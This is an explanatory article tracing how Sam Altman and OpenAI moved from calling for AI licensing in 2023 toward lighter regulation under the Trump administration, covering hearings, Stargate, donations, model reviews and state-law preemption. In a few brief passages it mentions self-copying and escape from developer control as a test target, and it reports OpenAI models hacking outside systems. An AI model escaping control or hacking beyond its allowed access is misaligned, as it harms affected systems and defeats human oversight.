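# OpenAI's and Sam Altman's turn toward the Trump administration on AI policy

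## Altman's Senate testimony in 2023 and 2025

In May 2023, during Joe Biden's presidency, Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, asked the US Senate for an agency that would license the most powerful AI models. In May 2025, with Donald Trump back in office, he told another Senate committee that a system of government approval for AI would be "disastrous". By then OpenAI had announced Stargate, a data centre venture, at Trump's White House and had asked the administration to override state AI laws. Critics say Altman changed his views to suit the new government. Others say he had good reasons to change them, or that he changed them less than it seems.

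Much of the argument is about what a government may do about a frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Under licensing, a company needs the government's permission to build or release such a model, and the government can refuse or revoke that permission. Evaluation means testing a model for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone make a biological weapon. A government can require evaluation without gaining the power to block a release, so a person can consistently support compulsory tests and oppose licences. Federal preemption means that Congress passes a law overriding state laws on the same subject. Congress may replace those laws with strict federal rules, lenient ones, or none at all.

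### The hearing of 16 May 2023

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the first hearing, held by the Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law six months after ChatGPT's release. Altman testified beside Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for his criticism of current AI. In his opening remarks, Altman called government regulation "critical" but was tentative about its form. He said the government "might consider a combination of licensing and testing requirements" for models above some threshold of ability, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's official record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024).

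Altman went further when John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, asked each witness for two or three reforms they would make if they were king or queen for a day. He first proposed "a new agency that licenses any effort above a certain scale of capabilities", which could also withdraw the licence and enforce safety standards. Second, he wanted models to pass a set of tests before deployment, such as a test of whether a model can copy itself and escape from its developer's control. Third, he called for audits by experts from outside both the company and the agency. Kennedy asked if Altman would be qualified to run such a system, and Altman replied that he loved his current job.

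Altman had already given Lindsey Graham, a South Carolina Republican, much the same answer. Graham's model was the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which must license any nuclear power plant in the United States before it can be built. He asked whether an AI agency should be able to revoke a company's licence and so put it out of business. "Clearly, that should be part of what an agency can do," Altman said. Not everyone in the industry agreed. Montgomery told Graham she did not think the country needed a new agency, and argued instead for rules on particular uses of AI.

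Later accounts of the hearing tend to leave out the limits Altman put on his proposal. He told Mazie Hirono, a Hawaii Democrat, that he wanted licences for systems approaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), not for what the models of 2023 could do. He has loosely defined AGI as AI that can handle complex problems at a human level in many fields, and he told Hirono that getting there might take a long time. He told Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, that the law should not hold back smaller companies, start-ups, open-source developers or independent researchers, who could work under lighter rules. He thought the easiest threshold to set would be the amount of computing power that goes into a model, but he preferred one based on ability. When Ossoff pressed him for examples, he suggested models that can manipulate people's beliefs or behaviour, and models that could help create new biological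 agents.

Peter Welch, a Vermont Democrat, asked what could go wrong with a regulatory agency. Altman first answered that it might slow American industry so much that "China or somebody else makes faster progress". He also feared that it would impose a burden OpenAI could handle but a smaller firm could not. He said the pressure should fall on OpenAI, Google and the few other leading companies. Marcus agreed and added the risk of regulatory capture, in which regulated companies come to control the regulator.

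Altman opposed one strong measure outright, a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's latest model. An open letter had called for the pause that spring. Altman told Josh Hawley, the subcommittee's senior Republican, that pausing for a set period was the wrong approach, and that what mattered was audits and safety standards that a model must pass before training. Taken literally, that would require a check even earlier than the one he described to Kennedy.

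### The hearing of 8 May 2025

Two years later Altman testified before the Commerce Committee, chaired by Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, at a hearing titled "Winning the AI Race". The other witnesses were Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD, Michael Intrator of the data centre company CoreWeave, and Brad Smith of Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI.

In his written statement, *Testimony of Sam Altman* (2025), Altman told senators that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI "during President Trump's time in office", which ends in January 2029. Most of the rest was about growth. "Infrastructure is destiny, and we need a lot more of it," he wrote, and he presented Stargate as a $500 billion investment that he had announced alongside the president. In one short paragraph on safety, he wrote that AGI would not reach its full potential unless it was safe, and that OpenAI therefore tested its models by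 attacking them to find their faults. He did not ask Congress for an agency, a licence or a compulsory test. Sharon Goldman of Fortune, in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S.* (2025), wrote that references to safety were absent, whereas the 2023 testimony had dozens. She overlooked the paragraph in the written statement, but she was right that Altman gave safety much less attention than in 2023.

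Just before Altman used the word "disastrous", Cruz had said that "standards" was often a code word for regulations, and that the European Union's standards had killed its technology industry. Cruz then attacked SB 1047, a 2024 California AI safety bill, as a plan for a "California DMV for AI model registration", a reference to the state office where Californians register their cars. He asked how harmful it would be to winning the AI race if America followed the EU and created "a heavy handed prior approval government regulatory process for AI". Altman answered, "I think that would be disastrous." The exchange is in the official record, the U.S. Senate's *Senate Hearing 119-143*.

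The question was loaded because it described the process as heavy-handed, which hardly anyone would favour. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat who spoke next, said he did not think anybody on his side of the committee was proposing European-style preapproval. But Altman's proposal to Kennedy can fairly be called "prior approval", since it included tests to pass before deployment and an agency able to withhold a licence. He did not tell Cruz that some lighter form of approval might be acceptable, or that he had once asked for one. He had therefore reversed his position on government permission before release.

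Most of Altman's answer to Cruz was about access to training data, building infrastructure and making chips in America, and he ended by saying he was nervous about "standards being set too early". He did not reject testing as such, and he was content for a government body to adopt standards once the industry had worked out what they should be. A news summary that circulated after the hearing reported that he had called it disastrous to make developers vet their systems before releasing them, but Cruz had not asked about that. Fox Business, in *China winning AI race would be 'catastrophic,' says Ted Cruz*, quoted Cruz afterwards as saying that all four witnesses agreed a heavy-handed approach would be disastrous. Su and Smith did say they agreed with Altman, but Intrator said only that a patchwork of rules would cause friction.

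Several other answers were milder than the famous one:

- **Standards.** Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, asked for a yes or no on whether the country needed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency, to set AI standards. The other three witnesses said yes. Altman said: "I do not think we need it. It can be helpful." In written answers after the hearing he was warmer, and suggested that NIST could advance the science of evaluations and help reconcile different countries' rules for managing the risks of frontier systems.
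- **Self-regulation.** Schatz asked if self-regulation was enough. Altman said no, and that "some policy is good", though it could easily go too far.
- **Outside testing.** John Hickenlooper, a Colorado Democrat, asked about independent evaluations that companies would undergo voluntarily. Altman called outside testers a critical part of OpenAI's process.
- **State laws.** Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, asked about a patchwork of state rules. Altman said it would be "quite bad" and that he could accept a single federal framework with a light touch. When Cruz asked about a ten-year "learning period" in which states could not issue comprehensive AI rules, Altman was unsure what that meant but liked the idea of one federal approach.

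Altman's 2025 answers still favored tests and outside experts, as his 2023 reply to Kennedy had, but no longer called for making them mandatory. Under his 2023 proposal, a company could not have sold a model that failed its tests. In 2025 he praised evaluations that companies could choose to undergo, and he named no binding federal rule for frontier models that he would support.

### When the change began

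If Trump's return to power caused the change, OpenAI's conduct under Biden should have matched the 2023 testimony. It did so only in part.

Marcus (2025) points out in *Two Years Ago Today in AI History* that OpenAI was lobbying to weaken the EU's AI Act while Altman was telling Congress that he supported regulation, and that Altman threatened to pull the company out of Europe. He made the threat about a week after the Senate hearing and withdrew it within days. In June 2023, Time published a paper that OpenAI had sent to European officials the year before. In it, OpenAI argued that general-purpose systems like GPT-3 were not in themselves "high-risk", a label that would have brought strict duties. OpenAI was less supportive of regulation in its lobbying than Altman was in his testimony, but the two positions do not flatly conflict, since Altman had also told Hirono that the models of the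 day did not need licences.

Cruz was wrong to offer California's SB 1047 as a case of prior approval, because the bill set up no licensing agency and gave no official the power to approve a model before release. As Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) describes it in *A Live Look at the Senate AI Hearing*, the bill would have required the developer of a frontier model to tell the state that it was training one, share its safety plan and take reasonable care against catastrophe. The bill also required independent audits. Cruz was also wrong to say that it had been "overwhelmingly defeated". The California legislature passed it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024.

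OpenAI opposed the bill in August 2024, five months before Trump took office. Jason Kwon, then the company's chief strategy officer, wrote to state senator Scott Wiener, who introduced the bill, that rules for frontier models should come from the federal government and that a patchwork of state laws would slow innovation. Two former OpenAI researchers, William Saunders and Daniel Kokotajlo, replied in a public letter that Altman had repeatedly called for regulation but opposed it once there was an actual bill. In September, more than a hundred current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, signed a letter urging Newsom to approve the bill.

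The charge of an about-face predates the second Trump administration, and Trump's election cannot explain the whole change. Kwon's argument was consistent with the 2023 testimony, in which Altman had asked for a federal agency, not state ones. But SB 1047 contained much of what Altman had listed for Kennedy and left out the licence, which companies would find hardest to accept, and OpenAI still opposed it. The appeal to federal action also created an expectation that OpenAI would support federal rules. In May 2025 Altman testified before the federal legislators who could have written them, and he asked for a light touch.

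### The charge of an about-face and the replies

Cristiano Lima-Strong (2025), introducing the Tech Policy Press *Transcript* of the second hearing, wrote that it marked a notable shift in posture for industry leaders such as Altman. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy analyst whom Mowshowitz quotes, said that under Biden the discussion was about reining AI in and Altman proposed a licensing agency, while under Trump it was about building AI out and Altman called required approval disastrous. Mowshowitz's post also includes a fairly mild explanation, that Altman was representing his business and fitting in with the changed mood.

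Marcus is less forgiving, partly because he had vouched for Altman. In 2023, sitting next to Altman, he told the senators that Altman's sincerity about the dangers was physically apparent. Two years later Marcus wrote that he had believed Altman and probably should not have, and that Altman is "phenomenal at reading the room". He also cites the first hearing, where Altman told Kennedy that he had no equity in OpenAI but did not mention an indirect stake through Y Combinator. That omission bears on Altman's candour more than on his views about licensing. The record does not support Marcus's claim that Altman tried to block regulation at every turn in 2025, since Altman told Schatz that self-regulation was not sufficient.

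Mowshowitz counters that "light touch" is code for essentially no rules, and that Altman gives up nothing by making general remarks about guardrails. This view gained some support that month when a House committee put into its budget proposal a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, with no federal rules to replace them.

Altman briefly explained his change of position on regulation to Schatz, saying that as he had learned more about how the world works, he had become "more afraid that it could go too far". His one concrete example was Europe, where OpenAI's new products often arrive late because, he told Eric Schmitt of Missouri, a model must go through a long process before release. These delays are a real drawback, and he could have learned about them from experience after 2023. But his explanation is hard to reconcile with his forecasts. In 2023 he wanted licences because AGI was coming,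 perhaps slowly, and by 2025 he expected it within four years. By his earlier reasoning, the need for a licensing agency had become more urgent, and he did not explain to the committee why his fear of overregulation outweighed the nearer date.

Competition with China is a better defence. Altman told Cruz that America's lead was "not a huge amount of time", and if that is right, months of waiting for approval could erase that lead. It was also the first danger he named to Welch in 2023, so he did not invent the concern for a Republican chairman. But at that time he treated it as something to guard against when designing an agency, and told Welch that America could lead and still work on global rules. He did not claim in 2025 that a Chinese breakthrough had changed his mind. When Cruz asked about DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model had alarmed investors that January, Altman said it was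 "not a huge deal".

It can also be argued that the 2023 proposal, rather than his later position, served OpenAI's interests. At the first hearing, Hawley warned that agencies usually end up controlled by the companies they are supposed to watch, and Blumenthal warned that rules can help "the big guys to get bigger". Altman's proposal exempted small firms, but a start-up that wanted to build a frontier model would still have needed a licence from an agency that already licensed OpenAI and its largest rivals. Altman even told Cory Booker of New Jersey that having few companies at the frontier had some benefit, because they would be easier to watch, though he also saw danger in it. This argument favours his later position, whatever his motives, but others make it for him. In 2025 Altman objected to requiring government approval because it would slow American companies down, and did not say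 that it would shield OpenAI from competitors.

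## The Stargate announcement and OpenAI's dealings with the Trump White House

On 21 January 2025, Trump's first full day back in office, Altman stood beside him at the White House to announce Stargate. This was less than four months before Altman told Cruz that prior approval would be disastrous. The day before the announcement, Trump had revoked Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which had required developers of the most powerful models to share their safety-test results with the government. Just Security notes that the revocation kept a promise in the Republican platform, which said the order "hinders AI innovation".

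### The announcement of 21 January 2025

Larry Ellison, chairman of the software company Oracle, and Masayoshi Son, who runs the Japanese investment group SoftBank, also took part. In *Remarks on Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure Development and an Exchange With Reporters*, Trump (2025) described Stargate as a new American company that would invest "$500 billion at least" and create more than 100,000 American jobs "almost immediately". OpenAI was more careful about the money in *Announcing The Stargate Project* (2025), writing that Stargate "intends to invest" $500 billion over four years and would begin deploying $100 billion at once. It promised "hundreds of thousands" of jobs but set no date for them. Neither Trump nor OpenAI said how many of the jobs would last beyond construction.

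Stargate was privately funded. Its first shareholders were SoftBank, OpenAI, Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, with SoftBank responsible for the finances and OpenAI for operations. Trump said he would use "emergency declarations" to get the project built, and that the companies could generate electricity at their own sites. Power is one of the main limits on how fast a company can open a large data centre, so this help was valuable to OpenAI even without a subsidy.

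In return, the three men gave Trump the credit. Son told him, "We wouldn't have decided unless you won." Altman said that "we wouldn't be able to do this without you, Mr. President". Ellison thanked Trump in much the same words, but then mentioned that builders were already at work on the first data centres, ten buildings in Abilene, Texas. That work had begun under Biden, who, Just Security points out, signed an order a week before leaving office to lease federal land for very large data centres. Trump's election may have made the plan bigger or faster, but the first site did not depend on it.

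OpenAI also gained some independence from Microsoft, its largest investor and until then its exclusive cloud provider. Microsoft announced the same day that it would keep only a right of first refusal, so OpenAI could use other providers if Microsoft could not meet its needs. Oracle's shares rose 7% that day, according to *What is the ‘Stargate’ AI project?* (Nolan, 2025).

### Whether the money existed

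Elon Musk challenged the figures within hours. "They don't actually have the money," he wrote on X, adding that SoftBank had secured well under $10 billion. Altman replied that this was wrong and invited him to visit the first site. Musk had a conflict of interest, since he owned a rival AI company, xAI, and was suing OpenAI. He was also leading Trump's drive to cut government spending, so one of the president's closest allies was attacking a project the president had just praised.

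Later reports partly supported Musk. Data Center Dynamics, relaying a report in The Information, put the stakes of OpenAI and SoftBank at $19 billion each and expected another $7 billion from Oracle and MGX together. That left $55 billion of the first $100 billion to raise. Axios' *How is Stargate's $500B getting funded?* (2025) said SoftBank would raise part of the first $100 billion as debt from outside lenders. Companies often borrow to build data centres, and the gap does not prove the plan lacked substance. But when the partners said they would start deploying $100 billion "immediately", they had lined up less than half of it in equity.

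By September 2025, part of the Abilene campus was running, and OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank had named five more American sites. Most of the project was still only planned, but the companies said it would total nearly seven gigawatts of power, about the output of seven large nuclear reactors, and more than $400 billion of investment over three years.

### Altman's change of mind about Trump

Altman had publicly opposed Trump, accusing him in 2016 of promoting "casual racism, misogyny, and conspiracy theories" (Nolan, 2025, *Sam Altman credits Trump for ‘vibe shift’ in Silicon Valley*). By the time of the Stargate event, he had personally given $1 million to Trump's inaugural fund. On 22 January, the day after the event, he wrote on X that watching Trump more carefully had "really changed my perspective on him". He wished he had "done more of my own thinking", and said he had fallen into the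 "npc trap". "NPC", the term for a computer-controlled video-game character, is online slang for someone who repeats other people's opinions. Altman expected to disagree with Trump on some things but thought the president would be "incredible for the country in many ways".

In February Altman told The Times Tech Podcast that Silicon Valley had undergone a "vibe shift" since Trump took office. He called the new administration a "breath of fresh air" and criticised Biden's as unfriendly to technology and business. He hoped America would now build chip factories, data centres and power plants.

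It is hard to tell from these statements how much of the change was sincere. Altman did not retract any specific criticism from 2016, and his January post did not cite any policy as his reason for reconsidering. The gift came before he announced his change of view, which is consistent with wanting good relations with whoever was president, but also with having been changing his mind for months. His February remarks are easier to believe because they concern building, on which he and Trump agreed. Many other technology executives were courting Trump at the time, and Altman would have stood out more if he had kept his distance.

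### The gift to MAGA Inc.

The largest donation came from Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president and co-founder, and his wife Anna, who gave $25 million in September 2025 to MAGA Inc., the main super PAC supporting Trump. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but may not coordinate its spending with candidates. The donation became public when MAGA Inc. reported its donors to the Federal Election Commission around the start of 2026.

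News accounts of the filing differ on who gave the $25 million. Bloomberg Government's *Schwarzman, OpenAI’s Brockman Boost $102 Million Trump War Chest* (2026) credits all of it to Brockman, while The Independent's *Trump-affiliated super PAC saw lots of first-time donors giving $1m* reports $12.5 million each from him and his wife. The $25 million was nearly a quarter of the $102 million that MAGA Inc. raised between 1 July and 22 December. The couple gave another $25 million that autumn to Leading the Future, a super PAC funded by the AI industry. Brockman's largest previous federal contribution was $2,700 to Hillary Clinton's campaign in 2016, according to NOTUS's *A New Generation of MAGA Megadonors Is Emerging*.

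Critics infer that the money was meant to buy policy. The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute that campaigns for limits on political money, points out that MAGA Inc. took 96% of its funds from donors of $1 million or more, and that many of them stand to benefit from Trump's policies. It cites the Brockmans as an example. OpenAI had a great deal at stake in Washington, including power supplies for data centres and the fate of state AI laws.

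The reply is that the Brockmans gave their own money, and that Brockman did so out of conviction. He said publicly that he supported policies that advance American innovation. *OpenAI cofounder backs Trump with millions, arguing AI is bigger than politics*, a second-hand account in Attack of the Fanboy, reports that he later told WIRED his giving was about AI policy, not party. This is a fair answer to anyone who accuses him of having become a Republican, but it does little to rebut the critics' charge, because it confirms that he gave the money with AI policy in mind. His personal interests are also hard to separate from the company's, since he helped found OpenAI and is its president.

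Brockman's September 2025 gift came too late to explain Stargate, the revocation of Biden's order or the AI Action Plan, the administration's AI policy programme of July 2025. Trump had chosen light regulation before Brockman gave MAGA Inc. any money. The gift came about three months before Trump's December order against state AI laws, but that order fitted what the administration already wanted. The timing does not rule out an attempt to influence policy, since a donor may pay to keep a policy as well as to get one. On 4 September, Trump gave a dinner for technology leaders, including Altman and Brockman, that the White House's *President Trump, Tech Leaders Unite to Power American AI Dominance* (2025) presented as building on the Action Plan. No public evidence shows that anyone discussed the donation that evening or promised anything for it.

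### Government review of GPT-5.6 and Astra

In 2026 the administration began to take an interest in the models themselves. The immediate reason was their growing skill at finding software flaws that criminals or foreign governments could exploit. In May Trump put off an executive order on the subject. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) attributes the delay to persuasion by industry figures. On 2 June Trump signed a weaker version, which asked companies to give the government early access to powerful models and cut the review period from 90 days to 30 (Semafor, *Trump signs AI order after delay*, 2026). As the law firm Alston & Bird stresses, the order expressly disclaims any power to create licensing, preclearance or permitting requirements, so on paper the government could evaluate models but not block them.

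Later in June the Commerce Department used another government power, export controls, to bar foreigners from using Mythos 5 and Fable 5, two models made by OpenAI's main rival, Anthropic. Anthropic disputed the order but had to withdraw both models from the market altogether. It returned them to the market around the end of the month after adding cybersecurity safeguards.

On 24 June, while Anthropic's models were still offline, Altman told his staff that OpenAI would at first release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners, because the government had asked it to. He said this was the best way to get the model to everyone as soon as possible, according to a person who spoke to The Information. The request came from the White House's cybersecurity office and its science and technology office. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) called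 it the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

OpenAI complied, but with reservations. Its launch statement, quoted in Fortune (2026), said it had told the government which partners were participating. The company also said it did not believe that "this kind of government access process should become the long-term default", the German broadcaster DW reported.

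Two weeks later, OpenAI said the government had approved general release, which followed on 9 July. A White House official denied this, telling Axios that "No such permission is required or granted" and that decisions on timing "rest entirely with the companies" (*Scoop*, 2026). The official was right about the text of the order, but OpenAI had just watched the government take a competitor's products off the market and could reasonably doubt that it could refuse without consequences. A request made under those conditions works much like licensing, without the published criteria or right of appeal that a licensing law would normally provide.

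Altman's comments were milder than his company's statement. On the day of the release he told CNBC that OpenAI had made "many changes" during a "collaborative back and forth" with officials including Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, and Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, but he did not say what the changes were. According to Smillie (2026), in *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*, he thought government testing was good "as long as the process is understandable, fair and quick". Fourteen months after his answer to Cruz, OpenAI had been through something close to prior approval, and Altman was asking mainly that the process run smoothly.

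Outsiders could not understand the process. In August the administration reviewed its model evaluation framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and others, but declined to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a foreign policy think tank, called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology, Fortune (2026) reported. Because the framework is secret, outsiders cannot check whether the government treats companies alike.

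The government gave Anthropic an order but only made a request of OpenAI. Anthropic's models were already on sale and OpenAI's was not, so the government had a gentler option with OpenAI. OpenAI also agreed to what officials wanted. A critic might suspect that Brockman's $25 million gift made the difference, but it did not spare OpenAI from a restriction that no American company had faced before a launch.

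OpenAI went through another review before releasing Astra, its first model to reach the level of hacking ability that the company calls "critical" and says requires stronger safeguards. Altman called the review a "productive process" at a meeting of G20 technology ministers in North Carolina on 2 September. He told Axios in an interview (*Altman raises stakes on government scrutiny as AI advances*) that the review was voluntary, "but we of course did it". He also said that after his 2023 testimony he had expected Congress to set up a basic framework for advanced AI, and that it had not. He blamed the speed of the technology and the difficulty of getting Congress to do anything big. He did not mention that he had recommended a light touch when senators asked him in 2025 what they should do.

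### The call for slower development and the White House accord

Within two weeks Altman was publicly at odds with the president's message. In early September Jacob Coxon, a safety researcher who had worked at both OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of "gambling with our lives". Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for a global slowdown. On 13 September Altman said that OpenAI too would welcome a slower pace, so that AI models' abilities did not "get ahead of alignment and monitoring" (alignment is the work of making models behave as intended). He also said he would welcome a federal framework with "consistent safety requirements for frontier AI" and was excited by ideas such as independent auditors.

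Trump was not persuaded, and wrote the next day that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". He also claimed there was a conspiracy against AI that pleased only China. Vice President JD Vance accepted that there were risks but found it "a little bit weird" that companies were begging the government to regulate them. He compared it to a Trojan horse, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026). Hawley had voiced a similar suspicion at the 2023 hearing.

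Altman's call was vague because he set no speed or deadline. He also said that OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an exemption from antitrust law, which limits agreements between competitors. Two days earlier, he had told Vanity Fair that companies would need such an exemption to discuss slowing down together. The two remarks are consistent if he meant that each company could start on its own. Stan (2026) reports in *Sam Altman says the Trump AI accord is a start* that by early October OpenAI had, on its own, paused a training run and held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. Altman said the pause was needed because abilities were advancing faster than the work on alignment and monitoring could safely allow.

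Trump responded to the industry's worries with a voluntary pact. On 29 September he received technology executives at the White House, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The accord is more modest than its name suggests, because Trump prefers "super intelligence" as a term for AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) explain in *AISN #83*. Brockman signed for OpenAI. Altman spent the day at the company's developer conference, where he gave the main speech.

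The one-page accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. It mentions future "laws or regulations" only vaguely. Basu (2026) reports in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "tremendous self-policing". David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. On the same day, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. An outside evaluator might have caught that sort of failure, but under the accord the companies would face no legal penalty for ignoring the evaluator.

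Altman told Vanity Fair on 2 October that the accord was "a good start" and "much better than nothing", though in some sense it "has no real power". He expected it to have some force among the companies because people would point to it, but said that "we are going to need more over time". He had told Schatz in May 2025 that self-regulation was not enough, and he still thought so after OpenAI signed the accord, which relied on self-regulation.

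Altman was less clear about how much more he wanted. When Politico asked how OpenAI's view of new rules differed from Anthropic's, he said the world "should accept some bad things happening" for the sake of the technology's benefits and people's freedom to use it, but he made an exception for catastrophic risks. Amodei had proposed a regulator modeled on the Federal Aviation Administration that could block or reverse the release of an unsafe model. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *Sam Altman says the world has to accept the ‘bad things’*, compares the two positions and judges that the accord falls well short of Amodei's plan. In 2023, Altman had described to Kennedy a regulator with similar powers.

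## OpenAI's proposals to override state AI laws

Seven weeks after the Stargate announcement, OpenAI asked the Trump administration to shield AI companies from state law. The White House science office had invited comments on its planned AI Action Plan, and on 13 March 2025 OpenAI sent a 15-page reply signed by Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs. By June 2026 the company still wanted Congress to override some state laws, but it now wanted mandatory federal rules in their place.

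### The exchange offered in March 2025

Lehane (2025) proposed a "voluntary partnership" between AI companies and the federal government. Companies that joined would keep the government informed about the risks and abilities of their models, and officials could test the models on secure federal premises. The Commerce Department would run the partnership, perhaps through a "reimagined" version of its AI Safety Institute, which the administration later renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

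In return, the companies would get classified intelligence about threats, an easier path to government contracts and protection for the information they shared. They would also get "liability protections including preemption" of state rules on frontier model security. Lehane's example of such a rule was SB 1047, the California bill that Newsom had vetoed six months earlier. In an interview carried by Insurance Journal, Lehane said part of the incentive for sharing models should be that "you don't have to go through the state stuff".

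Lehane wrote that companies needed relief from "781 and counting" state AI bills, but he asked for preemption only of rules on frontier model security. Most of the bills had nothing to do with that. *What does OpenAI really want from Trump?* (Nguyen, 2025) reported that they covered matters such as political deception, sexual images made without consent and the use of AI to run utilities during natural disasters. Read literally, the request would have left most of the 781 alone, and no state had a frontier safety law in force at the time. But Lehane also wanted a guarantee that state laws would not undermine "America's innovation lead on AI", which could cover almost anything. Axios (2025), after interviewing him, wrote of protection from dozens of state laws.

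According to a footnote, preemption "will require an act of Congress". The administration could therefore set up the testing by itself, but it could not override state AI laws, which was the main reward.

Fortune (2025) noted that the proposed federal framework "would not set rules" and would only open a single "front door" to the government. In 2023 Altman had wanted an agency that could refuse a company a licence. Under Lehane's plan a company could decline testing, and he did not suggest that a company should lose its protection if its model did badly. When Axios asked Lehane about the change of tone since 2023, he said companies like OpenAI had become "pretty comfortable" with how they released their models, and that the biggest risk might be "missing out on the opportunity".

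Dean Ball, then at the Mercatus Center, a libertarian research institute, was sympathetic to light regulation but told Nguyen that OpenAI's idea of preemption "confuses me a little bit". Nguyen pointed out that OpenAI had offered no national framework to replace the laws states were writing. The proposed testing was a weak replacement because it had no pass mark, though OpenAI could argue that it counted as one, since only companies that took part would get the protection. Just Security compared the submissions and found that Google and the Business Roundtable, an association of chief executives, also asked for preemption. The Roundtable, though, wanted federal legislation that would also protect consumers.

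### The other requests and the AI Action Plan

The rest of the submission was about growth. Lehane wanted the government to defend AI companies' freedom to train on copyrighted works under American fair-use doctrine, and warned that if only Chinese developers had such access, "the race for AI is effectively over". He wanted to keep the three tiers of Biden's "diffusion rule", which sorted countries by their access to American AI chips, but to move many more countries into the top tier and lift its caps on computing power. For infrastructure, he proposed tax credits, loans, government purchase guarantees, faster permits and a national power-line programme on the scale of the 1956 interstate highways. He also wanted federal agencies to adopt AI faster, in part by shortening a security approval that took 12 to 18 months, and to pay for custom models trained on classified data.

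The administration published its Action Plan in July 2025, and much of it matched this list. The plan favoured exempting data centres from some environmental reviews, training more electricians, speeding up government adoption and having CAISI evaluate frontier models in partnership with their developers. It also called for checking Chinese models for back doors, as Lehane had. In October, OpenAI (2025) told the science office it was pleased with the plan's attention to chips, data, talent and energy. Many other submissions had asked for energy and faster adoption, and the administration already wanted both, so the overlap does not show that OpenAI wrote the policy.

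OpenAI got less of what it wanted on other issues. The plan did not address copyright, although Trump said at its launch that AI companies could not be expected to pay for every article their models learned from. The administration had dropped the diffusion rule entirely in May. Altman told Cruz he was "glad to see that rescinded", according to the Tech Policy Press transcript, two months after OpenAI had asked to keep the rule's structure. On state laws, which Lehane had put first, the plan called for agencies to steer AI funding away from states with burdensome rules, but also for Washington not to interfere with prudent ones. It included neither preemption nor liability protection.

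### The case for a single national law

Supporters of preemption point to the number of state AI bills. Nguyen counted 893 in 48 states less than 80 days into 2025, compared with 734 in all of 2024. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a right-leaning think tank, told Nguyen he had never seen anything like it in any field of policy. Oliver Roberts, who teaches law at Washington University in St. Louis, warned in Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI's Preemption Request Highlights State Laws' Downsides* (2025) that companies could face 50 different safety standards, each with its own reports and agency. At the May 2025 hearing, Altman said it was "very difficult to imagine" complying with 50 sets of regulations, according to PBS.

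However, most bills never become law, and companies often follow a large state's strict law everywhere. Fortune (2026) published an argument that the leading states were more likely to set a "de-facto national standard" than to produce a patchwork. Roberts partly agreed, complaining that California could dictate AI policy to the rest of the country. Thierer likewise stressed in *Adam Thierer Testimony, Hearing on "AI at a Crossroads"* that some states influence national markets far more than others. If they are right, a frontier developer's main problem is a single demanding set of rules written in California, and the dispute is about who should write those rules.

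The second argument is competition with China. Lehane wrote in 2025 that state laws burden American companies but are hard to enforce against Chinese ones. That is equally true of federal laws, so it is a better argument for light regulation than for national regulation.

A third argument supports preemption better. States have no classified intelligence and few specialists in biological or nuclear weapons, so they are badly placed to judge whether a model is dangerous. An opinion article on Fox News argued that a state acting alone can often do little more than hold a company liable after the harm. This is a good reason for the federal government to test models, but a weaker reason to stop a state from requiring a company to publish its safety plan or report an accident, because the state needs no classified intelligence to do that.

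Opponents doubt that Congress would replace the state laws it overrode with federal ones. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that Congress has been far slower than the states to deal with harms from new technology. EFF was discussing the 2025 moratorium, but the point applies to any preemption without a federal replacement. The Carnegie Endowment (2025), a foreign policy think tank, took a middle position, calling universal preemption "likely unnecessary for now" and suggesting that Congress begin with national security risks while states kept experimenting with transparency rules.

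### The Senate vote and Trump's December order

The ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws, usually called the moratorium, passed the House of Representatives in May 2025 as part of a budget bill. It went well beyond what Lehane had requested in March, because it would have covered nearly all state AI laws, not just rules on frontier models, and would not have required companies to undergo testing in return.

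Senators tried to save the moratorium by softening it. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, co-sponsored a five-year version but then turned against it, saying it could let large technology companies "continue to exploit kids, creators, and conservatives", according to the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strike the provision. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI regulation and had opposed the moratorium, credited a bipartisan coalition with the defeat.

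OpenAI's March submission does not show that the company supported the moratorium. Altman's answer to Cruz, two weeks before the House vote, is also inconclusive, because Cruz had asked in one sentence about the "learning period" or "some form of federal preemption". Six weeks after the Senate vote, OpenAI (2025) wrote to Newsom that the choice was between "clear national standards" and a patchwork of state rules, and urged California to align its rules with national and international ones. The moratorium contained no national standards, so the letter does not endorse it.

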